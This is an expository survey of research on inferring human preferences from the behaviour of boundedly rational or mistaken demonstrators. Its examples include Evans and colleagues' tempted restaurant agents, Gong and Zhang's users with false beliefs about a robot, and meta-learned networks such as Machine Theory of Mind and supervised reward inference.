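Boltzmann noise gives the same choice probabilities on easy and hard problems when the options have the same values. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a maze example. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to it when the route is easy to find. When the walls make the route harder to find without making it longer, the agent goes to the blue star. The values are the same in both mazes, so a Boltzmann agent would behave the same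 way in both.

Their alternative gives each agent an *inference budget*, a limit on how much computing it does before it acts. At each step, the agent draws a budget b from its own distribution over budgets. It is a *latent* budget because an observer sees only the resulting behaviour. In the maze, b is the number of steps the agent searches ahead. For each action, it looks at every state it can reach in b steps starting with that action, estimates how good each is, and keeps the highest estimate:

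Q(s, a) = the highest V(s′) among states s′ reachable in b steps that begin with a

V(s′) = [sum over exits i of Rᵢ · exp(−Dᵢ · Rᵢ)] / [sum over exits i of exp(−Dᵢ · Rᵢ)]

Rᵢ is the reward at exit i, and Dᵢ is the distance to it as if there were no walls. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Unlike the agent with a short horizon, it has a rough estimate of the value beyond its search. But the estimate ignores walls, so an agent with a small budget can walk into a dead end that is close to a good exit.

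Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. A learner that modelled the budgets predicted 44 per cent of their moves correctly, against 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model, but the agents were built from the same formulas as the learner. The chess results are better evidence about people. In chess, the budget is the number of positions the player's search examines. The budgets inferred from human games rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. When players were grouped by rating, the model that varied the budget predicted moves only slightly better than one that varied how the search explored, with 44.2 per cent correct against 43.8 per cent.

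Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, limit what the agent notices. Their simulated driver picks a subset C of the objects on the road at the start and drives perfectly for a world that contains only those. The probability of picking C is proportional to

exp(V(s, C) − number of objects in C + bias(s, C))

where V(s, C) is the reward that the resulting plan would really earn. The bias term makes some kinds of object easier or harder to notice. In one scene, hitting a parked car costs 100 and ice makes the car slip with probability 0.4. An unbiased optimal driver steers around both patches of ice. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the driver crosses the first patch and avoids the second, and with −100 it crosses both and may slide into the parked cars.

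The resulting carelessness is plausible, because the driver mostly overlooks things that matter little. The formula is less plausible as a description of how people direct their attention, since V(s, C) requires knowing the consequences of ignoring an object before deciding whether to look at it.

### Demonstrators made from language models

Asking a language model to play a person with a given bias may not reliably produce that bias. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, tested role-playing with the framing effect, in which people respond differently to "200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will die". They told four models to play either a pharmacist or an economics professor, expecting the professor to be less affected, and compared both with a model given no role. Only GPT-4o Mini behaved as they expected. With DeepSeek-v3, the professor was more susceptible than the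 pharmacist.

The CoBRA software sets the bias by measurement. A researcher specifies a framing effect of, say, 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. CoBRA then puts the model through classic psychology experiments and adjusts its prompt, internal activations or weights until the score matches. This controls the size of the bias more reliably than describing a character does. However, it has a serious drawback for training a preference learner, because it gives the model no reward function and so provides no record of what the simulated person really wanted.

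### What the recipes leave out

Most of these planners have one flaw at a fixed strength, but real flaws probably vary by task. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* assumes that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, but concedes that people are likely to have different biases in different tasks because they use different rules of thumb. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a driver from North Dakota, who has learned to watch for ice, and one from southern California, who may not have. A designer could make the flaw's strength depend on the task, but would then need to know how it varies.

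Flaws can also interact. In *Planning with Multiple Biases*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017) consider a person who values a single yoga class at 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, and attending the class then costs 12 in effort and fees. A deluxe membership costs 4, and attending then costs 10. The best plan is the basic membership, with a payoff of 19 − 1 − 12 = 6. Suppose the person has both *present bias*, which doubles the weight of whatever cost comes next, and *sunk-cost bias*, which makes quitting feel like losing half of what they have already paid.

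If they are naive about both biases, they buy the basic membership. When it is time for the class, going feels like 19 − 24 = −5 and quitting like −0.5, so they quit. If they are sophisticated about both, they foresee this. They also know that with 4 already paid for the deluxe membership, going would feel like 19 − 20 = −1 and quitting like −2, so they would go. They buy the deluxe membership, take the class and get a payoff of 5. A sophisticated person with present bias alone would buy nothing and get 0, so the second bias helps here. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in other cases the two biases can make each other worse.

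With these numbers, nobody with only one of the two biases buys the deluxe membership. A population of agents with one bias each therefore includes no one who pays extra to force themselves to go. A learner trained on this population would probably infer that someone who bought the deluxe membership liked the gym's other classes.

Finally, some flaws fade with practice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulate demonstrators who start out knowing nothing about the environment. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action, initially zero, and makes a Boltzmann choice based on those estimates. After each attempt, it updates the estimate for every action it took:

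Q(s, a) ← [N · Q(s, a) + y] / (N + 1)

N is the number of times it had taken that action in that state before, and y is what the latest attempt suggests the action is worth. Giles and Chan compute y in three ways:

- In *direct evaluation*, y is the discounted total of the rewards the agent went on to receive.
- In *Q-learning*, y is the immediate reward plus γ times the agent's current estimate for the next state.
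- *TD(λ)* blends the two, with λ = 0 giving Q-learning and λ = 1 giving direct evaluation.

Suppose action A usually yields an apple and action B a banana, and the agent likes only bananas, which are worth 1 to it. It tries A at random and, by a fluke, gets a banana. Its estimate for A rises from 0 to 1, and at β = 2 it picks A again 88 per cent of the time, even though A usually gives it the wrong fruit. After enough tries its averages become accurate, and in simple environments the agent should end up as an ordinary Boltzmann chooser. Its early choices contain errors that its later ones mostly lack, so a learner that assumes a fixed policy will misread some of its choices.

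## Inferring preferences, false beliefs and temptation together

In their 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues use the planners of their restaurant agents to infer what kind of agent took a short walk across the restaurant grid. They calculate how likely each possible agent was to take that walk, and from this they get a probability for each agent. They don't have to decide beforehand whether the walker was tempted, misinformed or careless, because they treat each of these as a hypothesis about the same walk.

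### Five unknowns at once

An agent in the model has five properties, and the learner infers all of them together:

- its *utilities*, the rewards it gets at each restaurant
- its *beliefs* at the start, such as how likely it thinks the noodle shop is to be open
- its *type*: whether it discounts the future at all and, if it does, whether it is naive or sophisticated about that
- its *discount constant* k, which sets how steeply later rewards lose value
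- its *noise*, which has the same role as the rationality coefficient β

The learner applies Bayes' rule to whole agents:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) · P(agent)

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the agent's choice rule assigns to each step of the observed walk. Under the prior, the agent's properties are independent, and each is uniformly distributed over a fixed interval.

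Evans and colleagues compute the answer by replacing each continuous property with a list of values and going through every combination. The answer is exact for the listed values, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten values each for two utilities, one belief, the discount constant and the noise, together with three types, make 300,000 agents. This is practical for a small grid with four places to eat but would not be for a city.

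The method uses Bayesian inference to compare the hand-written agents, rather than training a neural network, so anyone can see what the learner assumes about human error.

Those assumptions are stronger than the word "uniform" suggests. If k is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 4, there is an even chance that it is above 2. But a designer could just as well describe impatience by the weight on a reward one step away, 1/(1 + k), and make all values of that weight equally likely. The chance that k is above 2 is then one in six. The prior also gives no probability to agents outside the family. This excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-reversed agent, which pursues whatever it most dislikes, because the noise parameter cannot be negative. The model is therefore consistent with their theorem.

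### What one walk reveals

In the paper's first example, Alice, the naive agent, heads for the vegetarian café and ends up in the doughnut shop next to it. The learner is told that she is well informed and that the two doughnut shops are identical. A consistent agent that wanted doughnuts would have gone to the closer shop, so the learner infers that either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it. But she can't like it so much more that she would have walked past the doughnuts.

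A simplified version with one reward per restaurant and no cost for walking shows how narrow that range is. Suppose the closer doughnut shop is three steps from the start and the café is six. The route to the café passes a junction one step from the other doughnut shop and three from the café. With k = 1, Alice values the café at a seventh of its reward when she starts and the closer doughnut shop at a quarter, so she sets out for the café only if it is worth more than 1.75 doughnuts. At the junction, she values the café at a quarter of its reward and the other doughnut shop at half, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 2 doughnuts.

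| Discount constant k | Value of the café, in doughnuts, that produces Alice's walk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 to 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.75 to 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.86 to 2.33 |

The walk alone does not determine how much Alice likes the café, because each value of the discount constant k goes with a different range of utilities. Skalse and Abate call this *partial identifiability*. Evans and colleagues deal with it by reporting the joint distribution of utility and k, which shows which values go together.

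The paper's second example uses the long detour of Beth, the sophisticated agent. This time the noodle shop is closed, and the learner is not sure whether she knows. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, her choices may be noisy, or she may have wanted noodles and found the shop shut. The learner's inferences about her belief and her taste for noodles are now linked. If she was confident that the shop was open, the detour fits best with a strong taste for noodles, since only that would have taken her there. If she thought it was closed, the detour is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

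Beth's discounting and her liking for the café also have to be inferred together. If she cared little for the café, she would have gone straight to the doughnuts at any value of k. If she liked it very much compared with how steeply she discounts, she could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in and would not have needed the detour. The detour makes most sense in between, when she likes the café enough to take the extra steps but would give in to the doughnuts if she passed close to them.

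### Doughnuts two times out of three

The third example follows one agent over three walks on different maps. The agent eats at the doughnut chain on the first and third walks, and reaches the café on the second by taking Beth's detour. Counting visits would suggest that the agent prefers doughnuts. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 to the agent preferring the café.

The detour is the deciding evidence. It takes extra steps, which makes sense for someone who wants to reach the café and expects to give in to temptation near the doughnuts. The same person can easily end up with doughnuts on other maps. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise. With that much noise, it can make only vague predictions about the agent's next choice.

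A probability of 0.59 is still a weak conclusion. If the café and the doughnuts started out equally likely to be the favourite, three walks have moved the odds to only about 1.4 to 1 for the café. The figure also depends on how much noise, or carelessness, the designer expects in people's choices. Evans and colleagues report that it rises when they make high noise less likely in the prior, but not by how much. The detour is hard to explain without noise if the walker prefers doughnuts, whereas temptation can explain it if they prefer the café, so making noise less likely favours the café. Changing the shares of the agent types could also shift the figure.

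### How people read the same walks

To check whether these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. According to *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), a progress report from the project's funder, they assumed human judgement is a "gold standard" for simple everyday situations because preference-learning programs were still so primitive. They recruited the human judges through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

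In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent was well informed, and they had already watched two walks that pointed to a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice's walk were that the doughnuts tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred doughnuts, or the café was too far. Those for Beth's were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the walk, or meant to try the noodle shop. Temptation got the highest average rating for both walks.

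People favored temptation as the explanation partly because of the experiment's design. The earlier walks had made a plain preference for doughnuts unlikely, and the instructions had ruled out false beliefs. The result shows that people find temptation a good explanation once the main alternatives are removed.

The second experiment removed this help. People saw one walk with no history, did not know what the agent believed, and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". Some people brought up temptation unprompted; one wrote that it "was too much to fight". But false beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher, both in the model and among the people. For example, Alice might not have known that the closer shop was open, or she might have liked the other shop's doughnuts better.

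The model scores temptation lower because of the narrow ranges in the table above. It scores an explanation by averaging the probability of the walk over all agents that fit it, including those with the wrong utilities. In the simplified version with k = 1, if the café's and the doughnuts' utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same interval, only 3.6 per cent of naive agents like the café between 1.75 and 2 times as much as the doughnuts. Among consistent agents that prefer the farther shop's doughnuts to the closer shop's, two thirds also prefer them to the café, which is all that explanation requires. Temptation therefore starts at a large disadvantage, and the model needs repeated walks or background knowledge to overcome it.

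Evans and colleagues point out that the model and the people agreed on the three highest-scoring categories for both walks. With four categories, this only means that they both ranked "other" last. That category covers everything the model cannot represent, so the agreement suggests that the model left out few of the explanations that people think of. But it is a weak test of whether the model and people give those explanations similar weight.

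In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two doughnut visits and said which food the agent preferred. Of these, 27 people (54 per cent) chose the café. The paper gives a margin of 7 points at 95 per cent confidence, but 7 points is roughly one standard error for a sample of this size, and the 95 per cent margin is nearer 14. The true share could be from about 40 to 68 per cent, so the experiment cannot show that most people would choose the café. It does show that many people do not just count visits, since almost everyone would have answered "doughnuts" if they did.

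The 54 per cent is a share of people and the model's 0.59 is a degree of confidence, so their closeness means less than it seems to. If all 50 people had been 59 per cent confident in the café and had each given the answer they thought likelier, the share would have been 100 per cent.

Even perfect agreement between the model and human observers would show only that people interpret behaviour as the model does. Suppose a real diner takes Beth's route because she likes a long walk before lunch. Most observers might conclude that she was avoiding the doughnuts, and a model that matches their judgements would make the same mistake. A model built on people's shared assumptions about how others go wrong should agree with their judgements whether or not those assumptions are true. Evans and colleagues name two priorities for later work, which are finding an alternative to human judgement and using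 more realistic settings.

### Procrastinators and hasty planners

An earlier workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), applied the same approach to agents with other limits. Kumar's summary lists planners that use *Monte Carlo* simulation (simulating a number of random futures and averaging the results), two kinds of greedy or short-sighted planner, and a scenario in which time-inconsistent agents procrastinate. A single short model covered all of these, and the team released its agents in an open-source library with an online textbook.

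A Monte Carlo planner can go wrong even without odd preferences or beliefs. If a route has a one-in-ten chance of ending badly and the agent simulates five trips along it, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them will end badly. In that case the agent takes the route without expecting trouble, and an observer who assumes careful planning concludes that it doesn't mind the bad ending.

Kumar also reports the stronger result that a learner that assumes optimal planning can make arbitrarily bad mistakes in these scenarios. Procrastination shows how this could happen. Suppose that filling in a form takes 1 unit of effort, and every day of delay brings a fee of 0.6 the next day. A naive agent with k = 1 halves tomorrow's total of 1.6 to 0.8, which is less than the effort of 1 today, so it puts the form off and expects to do it tomorrow. The next day it faces the same comparison and puts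 the form off again.

After 30 days, the agent has paid 18 units in fees to avoid 1 unit of effort. A learner that assumes optimal planning infers that avoiding the effort is worth at least 18 units to the agent, and after 300 days at least 180. The true value is always 1, so the error grows without limit as more data comes in, as long as the agent keeps delaying.

The project's original plan included tests on real-world data, but both papers used invented scenarios simple enough for a reader to judge the inferences by eye.

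### False beliefs about how a robot moves

Alice and Beth may be wrong about whether a shop is open, but they know what happens when they take a step. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) considers people who are wrong about how actions work. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for skipping the living room, although skipping it was sensible.

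The data are a user's ratings of a robot's behaviour. Gong and Zhang assume that the user imagines a policy the robot ought to follow, given the user's reward function and idea of how the robot works. The expected rating is the top rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that this policy gives to the robot's actual steps. If the top rating is 5 and the robot takes two steps with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.4 and the expected rating is 2.

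The learner has to infer both the reward function and where the user thinks each action leads in every state. A 7-by-7 grid with four actions has 196 such beliefs, and their possible combinations are far too many to enumerate. Gong and Zhang use *variational inference*, which approximates the posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simple family of probability distributions until the match is as close as possible.

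They tested this on simulated users. The grid had a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. Some users believed the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped, and others had all four directions mixed up. The errors below are distances between the learned and the true rewards, so lower is better.

| Method | User's belief about the commands | Error, up and down swapped | Error, all directions mixed up |
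|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | Inferred | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Earlier joint method, adapted to ratings | Inferred | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method with the belief fixed | Assumed correct | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method | Assumed correct | 23.32 | 28.02 |

The version with the belief fixed gives the cleanest comparison because it differs from the full method only in that respect, whereas maximum-entropy IRL learned from demonstrations of the user's imagined policy rather than from ratings. The simulated users appear to follow the same rating rule that the learner assumes, which real users may not.

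With swapped commands, the two methods that assume a correct belief converged on the opposite of the true reward. In a corridor, for example, a user who wants the robot at the top but thinks "down" moves it up will rate "down" highly. So will a user who understands the commands and wants the robot at the bottom. A learner that assumes everyone understands the commands has to conclude that both users want the robot at the bottom.

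The corridor also shows how much ambiguity remains for a learner that does infer beliefs. Both users give much the same ratings away from the two ends, so the learner has to rely on the ratings near the ends and on its prior. Gong and Zhang accept that the solution is not unique and that an unknown belief adds to the ambiguity. They argue, though, that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only when the procedure that turns rewards and beliefs into behaviour is unknown. This seems right, since each rating does restrict the possible combinations of reward and belief when the rating rule is fixed. But the inference then depends on whether that rule is correct, and Gong and Zhang chose it by hand.

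They also ran a study with real people, who rated a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain the robot can carry an umbrella, but it may then spill the coffee. One group watched seven demonstrations by a wheeled robot, and the other watched seven by a humanoid. The number was kept small so that people would not learn much about the robot from them. Each group had 20 recruits, of whom 12 gave usable answers. Before watching, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

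| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a spill when it uses the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

From the ratings alone, Gong and Zhang's method inferred that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, as the answers indicated. That expectation was wrong, because the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill than the wheeled robot. When the method was set to assume that people held the correct belief, it inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

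This is a better check than asking bystanders, because the people who gave the ratings also stated their own preferences. But it is small, with 12 people per group, and the differences are only just statistically significant (p = 0.047 for spills and 0.027 for getting wet). It also tests only which group cared more, not whether the method got any one person's preferences right.

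## What a network learns from a simulated population

Evans and colleagues score every candidate agent again for each new walk, which limits their method to small grids. With *amortised inference*, a neural network does most of this computation once, while it is trained on simulated demonstrators. The trained network can then infer an answer from behaviour in a single pass, which takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to list the candidates for each new person.

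### The training loop

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the general procedure in four steps. For a preference learner, the steps are:

1. Clear the network's memory of the previous demonstrator.
2. Draw a new reward function and planner from the population.
3. Run the planner in one or more environments and record the behaviour.
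4. Show the network the behaviour, compare its answer with the truth, and adjust its weights slightly to reduce the error.

Training repeats these steps many thousands of times. The designer chooses what the network predicts, such as the demonstrator's next action, which any recording of behaviour contains, or the reward function, which only a simulation records. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network then learns about a new demonstrator only from that demonstrator's behaviour.

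### Why the population becomes the prior

The usual measure of error is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Take the earlier population of simulated smokers and abstainers. Of 10,000 such demonstrators, about 1,500 want to abstain but give in to temptation in the pub, and about 500 want to smoke but abstain at home out of habit. All 2,000 behave identically, so the network has to give them all the same probability p of wanting to abstain. Its average loss on them is

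L(p) = −0.75 · ln(p) − 0.25 · ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 at p = 0.5, falls to a minimum of 0.56 at p = 0.75, and is 0.65 at p = 0.9. It matches the earlier calculation from the population's shares, which the network was not given but learned from how often each wish came with that behaviour.

The general argument has the same form. Let τ stand for a demonstrator (a reward function together with a planner) and P(τ) for its share of the population. A stretch of behaviour x then turns up in the training data with probability

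ξ(x) = sum over τ of P(τ) · P(x | τ)

Suppose the network gives x the probability q(x). Its average loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses ξ itself by

sum over x of ξ(x) · log[ξ(x) / q(x)]

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is never negative, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average of log(q/ξ) is at most log 1 = 0. It is zero only if q equals ξ, so reducing the loss pushes the network towards ξ. The predictions that ξ makes about the next action are

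ξ(next | x) = sum over τ of P(next | x, τ) · P(τ | x), where P(τ | x) ∝ P(τ) · P(x | τ)

The last expression is Bayes' rule with P(τ) as the prior. A fully trained network therefore predicts as if it computed a posterior over demonstrators, although nobody programmed it to.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) set out this Bayesian account of meta-learning. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on prediction and gambling tasks. The trained networks behaved like the Bayes-optimal solutions, and their internal computations were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

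### What the argument needs

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) names two conditions for a network to learn the Bayesian solution. Some setting of the network's weights must represent that solution, and training must find that setting. A third condition, that new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training behaviour, is harder for a preference learner to meet. A network that is trained on simulated demonstrators and then given real people's behaviour breaks this condition unless the simulation happens to match those people.

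If the designer leaves out a type of person τ, then P(τ) is zero, and by the formula the posterior for τ stays zero however much behaviour the network observes. The ideal learner divides its belief among the types that were included, and may become very confident in one of them. A real network may also meet behaviour that none of its simulated demonstrators could have produced. In that case the theory doesn't determine its answer, which depends on how the network generalises.

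Gaps between trained values are less of a problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that if a network trains on coins with biases drawn from the whole possible range, a coin whose exact bias never came up still falls within the training distribution. By the same reasoning, a population with discount constants spread from 0 to 4 should cover someone with a constant of 1.37, even if no simulated demonstrator had exactly that value.

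A network trained on the wrong population can be hard to correct. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with all biases equally likely, then looked for an opening sequence of flips that would make a network expect only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. No sequence worked perfectly, because flips that count as evidence for one bias also count against the other, and the network settles on a single value. Adjusting the weights did work. This suggests that showing a preference learner a few examples of real people before it reads a new one would not reset the share of each kind of demonstrator it learned in training.

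### One action by a stranger

*Machine Theory of Mind* shows most clearly that the population acts as a prior. In their first experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents with no goals. At every step, each agent picks one of five actions (up, down, left, right or stay) according to fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to one, with a setting called α that controls how even they are. At α = 0.01, nearly all the probability falls on one action, so an agent that moves left once will almost always do so again. At α = 3, the agents are erratic.

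The researchers trained a separate network, or *observer*, on 1,000 agents of each kind. They then showed it a new agent and asked what the agent would do next. If the observer has seen one action, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent will repeat it as

P(same action again) = (1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

This is 96 per cent for α = 0.01 and 25 per cent for α = 3. Before seeing any action, both observers would estimate it at 20 per cent. Their estimates differ so much after the same action only because they trained on different populations. The trained networks' estimates came close to these exact values, which Rabinowitz and colleagues considered unsurprising given what was already known about meta-learning.

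They also tested observers on the kind of agent missing from their training. The table gives the average KL divergence, in natural-log units, between an agent's true probabilities and the prediction after one observed action, where zero means a perfect prediction. The values follow from the Bayes formula. The mixed observer's training population is half of each kind.

| Population the observer expects | Tested on near-deterministic agents | Tested on erratic agents |
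|---|---|---|
| Near-deterministic | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| Erratic | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| Both kinds | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| None: always guesses one fifth for each action | 1.55 | 0.12 |

An observer that expects near-deterministic agents does about sixteen times worse on erratic ones than it would by ignoring the evidence and giving each action a probability of one fifth. It treats a single step left as near-proof of a fixed habit. The opposite error is less harmful, because an observer that expects erratic behaviour never becomes very confident after one action.

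The mixed observer does worse than each specialist on that specialist's kind of agent, but it avoids the largest errors. After one action, it estimates a 61 per cent chance of a repeat, halfway between the specialists' estimates. The second action is much more informative. If the agent repeats its first action, the probability that it is near-deterministic rises from 50 to 79 per cent; otherwise it falls to 5 per cent. A network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on both kinds of agent learned to make this inference without being given labels for them.

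### Agents that dislike walking

The next agents had goals, with each agent assigned its own rewards for four objects in a grid. Each usually had a strong preference for one object and lost 0.01 reward for every step. The agents planned by value iteration, so they made no mistakes. The observer learned what such agents generally do, so even with no record of an agent's past, it predicted that the agent would move out of corners or take the only object it could reach.

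Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for 20 per cent of the agents, which made these agents generally take the closest object. The observer adjusted its predictions after seeing a single earlier walk. If the agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the observer predicted that it would seek the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the closest object, the observer's predictions were more cautious, mostly that the agent would take something nearby again.

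A network is right to be cautious about inferring an agent's preferences when the agent takes the closest of the four objects. An ordinary agent's favourite is also the closest about a quarter of the time, while an effort-averse agent nearly always takes the closest. If 20% of agents are effort-averse, Bayes' rule gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or about an even chance that an agent that took the closest object is effort-averse.

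The reward function includes a dislike of walking, so an agent that settles for a nearby object is acting on its preferences. A short planning horizon could have produced many of the same walks, but those walks would then be mistakes. An observer that only predicts where agents go would not need to distinguish between the two populations where their walks are the same.

Later agents were neural networks that had learned to navigate. Some were blind, some could see a small window around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The observer inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour. It also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, according to which side they kept the walls on as they explored. So a network can learn distinctions from a simulated population that nobody designed into it. The blind agents'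 movements did not reveal which object they preferred, so the observer's estimate of their preference stayed at its prior.

### False beliefs the network never saw

The researchers next made agents that could be wrong about where objects were. An agent had to step on a marked square before going to its favourite object. One time in ten, the four objects swapped places as it did. The agent could see only a five-by-five window, so if the swap happened outside that window, the agent's next step was the same as if nothing had moved. The observer could see the whole grid, including every swap.

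This test adapts the Sally–Anne test from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the child has to say where the owner will look. The observer passed, predicting that a swap within the agent's view would change the agent's next step and that a distant swap would mostly leave it unchanged. But its predictions changed less sharply at the edge of the agent's view than the agent's behavior did, and it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

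Rabinowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in testing when they trained an observer on recordings without any swaps. The observer still predicted that agents would act on outdated beliefs about where an object was, even though its training recordings contained no examples of this.

A likely explanation is that agents with limited sight constantly reveal this limit, for example by walking past a favourite object just outside their field of view. The observer could learn from this that agents respond to what they have seen, which implies that an agent will hold a false belief once the world changes out of its sight. The result is an exception to the idea that a network learns only the flaws its designer included. But the training population did include limited sight, which causes this flaw, so the result doesn't show that a network trained only on patient agents would recognise temptation.

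### Good predictions without separate wants and beliefs

All these experiments used small grids, where the observer saw everything and never had to output a reward function. An extended version of the observer learned to state what an agent believed, but only because the researchers had trained the agents to report their beliefs and used the reports as labels. They doubted that this would scale, since people's beliefs are not available in that form.

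Researchers now commonly train networks on labels from a simulator. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a similar network in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using the game's record of each player's intentions, such as picking up an onion. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a network to estimate separately what an agent wants and what it believes.

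The agents are simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat. Each has lasting preferences and a set of beliefs about which places are open. Every place is open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. The network estimates an agent's preferences and beliefs from its earlier trips, then predicts its destination from both estimates and its current path.

The network recovered preferences fairly well and false beliefs poorly. It classified 76 per cent of the beliefs correctly, but no pedestrian thinks more than five places are closed, so answering "open" every time would score at least 79 per cent. A better measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of false beliefs the network found with the share of beliefs it flagged as false that were in fact false. The network's F1 score was 33 per cent, compared with zero for answering "open" every time.

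Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the part that estimates beliefs. Its accuracy in predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's, whereas removing the part that estimates preferences made the predictions much worse. Someone who skips a café because they think it is closed and someone who skips it because they dislike it both go elsewhere, and the network can predict this without identifying the reason.

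Forcing the prediction through explicit estimates still helped. When the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, the network picked the right destination 52 per cent of the time after seeing the whole path. A network with the same labels, but free to bypass the estimates, was right 44 per cent of the time.

### Training the network to output the reward

A designer can train a network directly to predict what someone wants. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does this without first learning the demonstrator's planner, a step that Shah and colleagues had included. The network compresses a set of recorded movements into a summary of the task, then uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

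With enough data, the network's answer provably converges to the *posterior mean*, which is the average reward over everything the demonstrator might want, weighted by probability. The proof assumes a sufficiently expressive network, training that finds the best weights, labelled states from everywhere the reward will matter, and new demonstrations drawn from the training distribution.

Schwarzer and colleagues also show that maximising the posterior mean gives the highest expected reward, so a helper that must act at once needs only the mean. But the mean doesn't show how uncertain the network is. A mean of zero for smoking could indicate that the person is indifferent, or that they are equally likely to love it or hate it. A helper that could ask a question before acting would benefit from knowing which of these is the case.

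The experiments used a simulated robot arm. Scores measure how close the arm or the object it is moving gets to the goal on average, with 0 for the starting distance and 1 for the goal itself. In one version, the demonstrator drew a circle around the goal's mirror image on the other side of the workspace and never reached for the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93 on the reaching task, against 0.96 for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods, which assume that demonstrators are roughly competent, all scored below zero. In another version, the demonstrator only gestured towards the place where an object should go. The policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, against 0.90 for the one trained on the true reward.

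The mirrored demonstrator resembles the sign-reversed agent in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which can't be told apart from a sensible agent by behaviour alone. The network infers the demonstrator's goal correctly because every demonstrator in its training data was mirrored and labelled with its true goal. A network trained on demonstrators that circle their goals directly would presumably infer from the same movement that the goal was at the opposite spot. Consistent errors did much less harm than random ones as long as different goals still produced different behaviour.

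Schwarzer and colleagues also ran their method on the grid worlds from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. After training on 5,000 examples, it scored close to the maximum for each of the twelve kinds of demonstrator, including the naive, short-sighted and overconfident ones. This version took the demonstrator's whole policy as input, which provides far more information than a few walks would.

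The method needs a lot of labelled data. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the score fell to 0.50 on the mirrored reaching task and to 0.02 on a harder pick-and-place task. Where the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes inferred high rewards in the wrong places, and the arm learned to exploit them. Each result also covers only one kind of demonstrator, so the experiments show that a network can learn to correct for a flaw known in advance, but not how well it could identify which of several flaws a new demonstrator has.

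### Keeping the prior adjustable

In all these networks, the prior is built into the weights, so a designer who doubts the simulated population has to retrain the network. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the network to stand in for the person. The network takes in what the person perceives and a set of parameters, such as how uncertain their senses are, what they expected beforehand and what they want to avoid. It outputs the best action for someone with those parameters. Training minimizes the simulated person's own expected loss, so nobody has to work out the right actions in advance.

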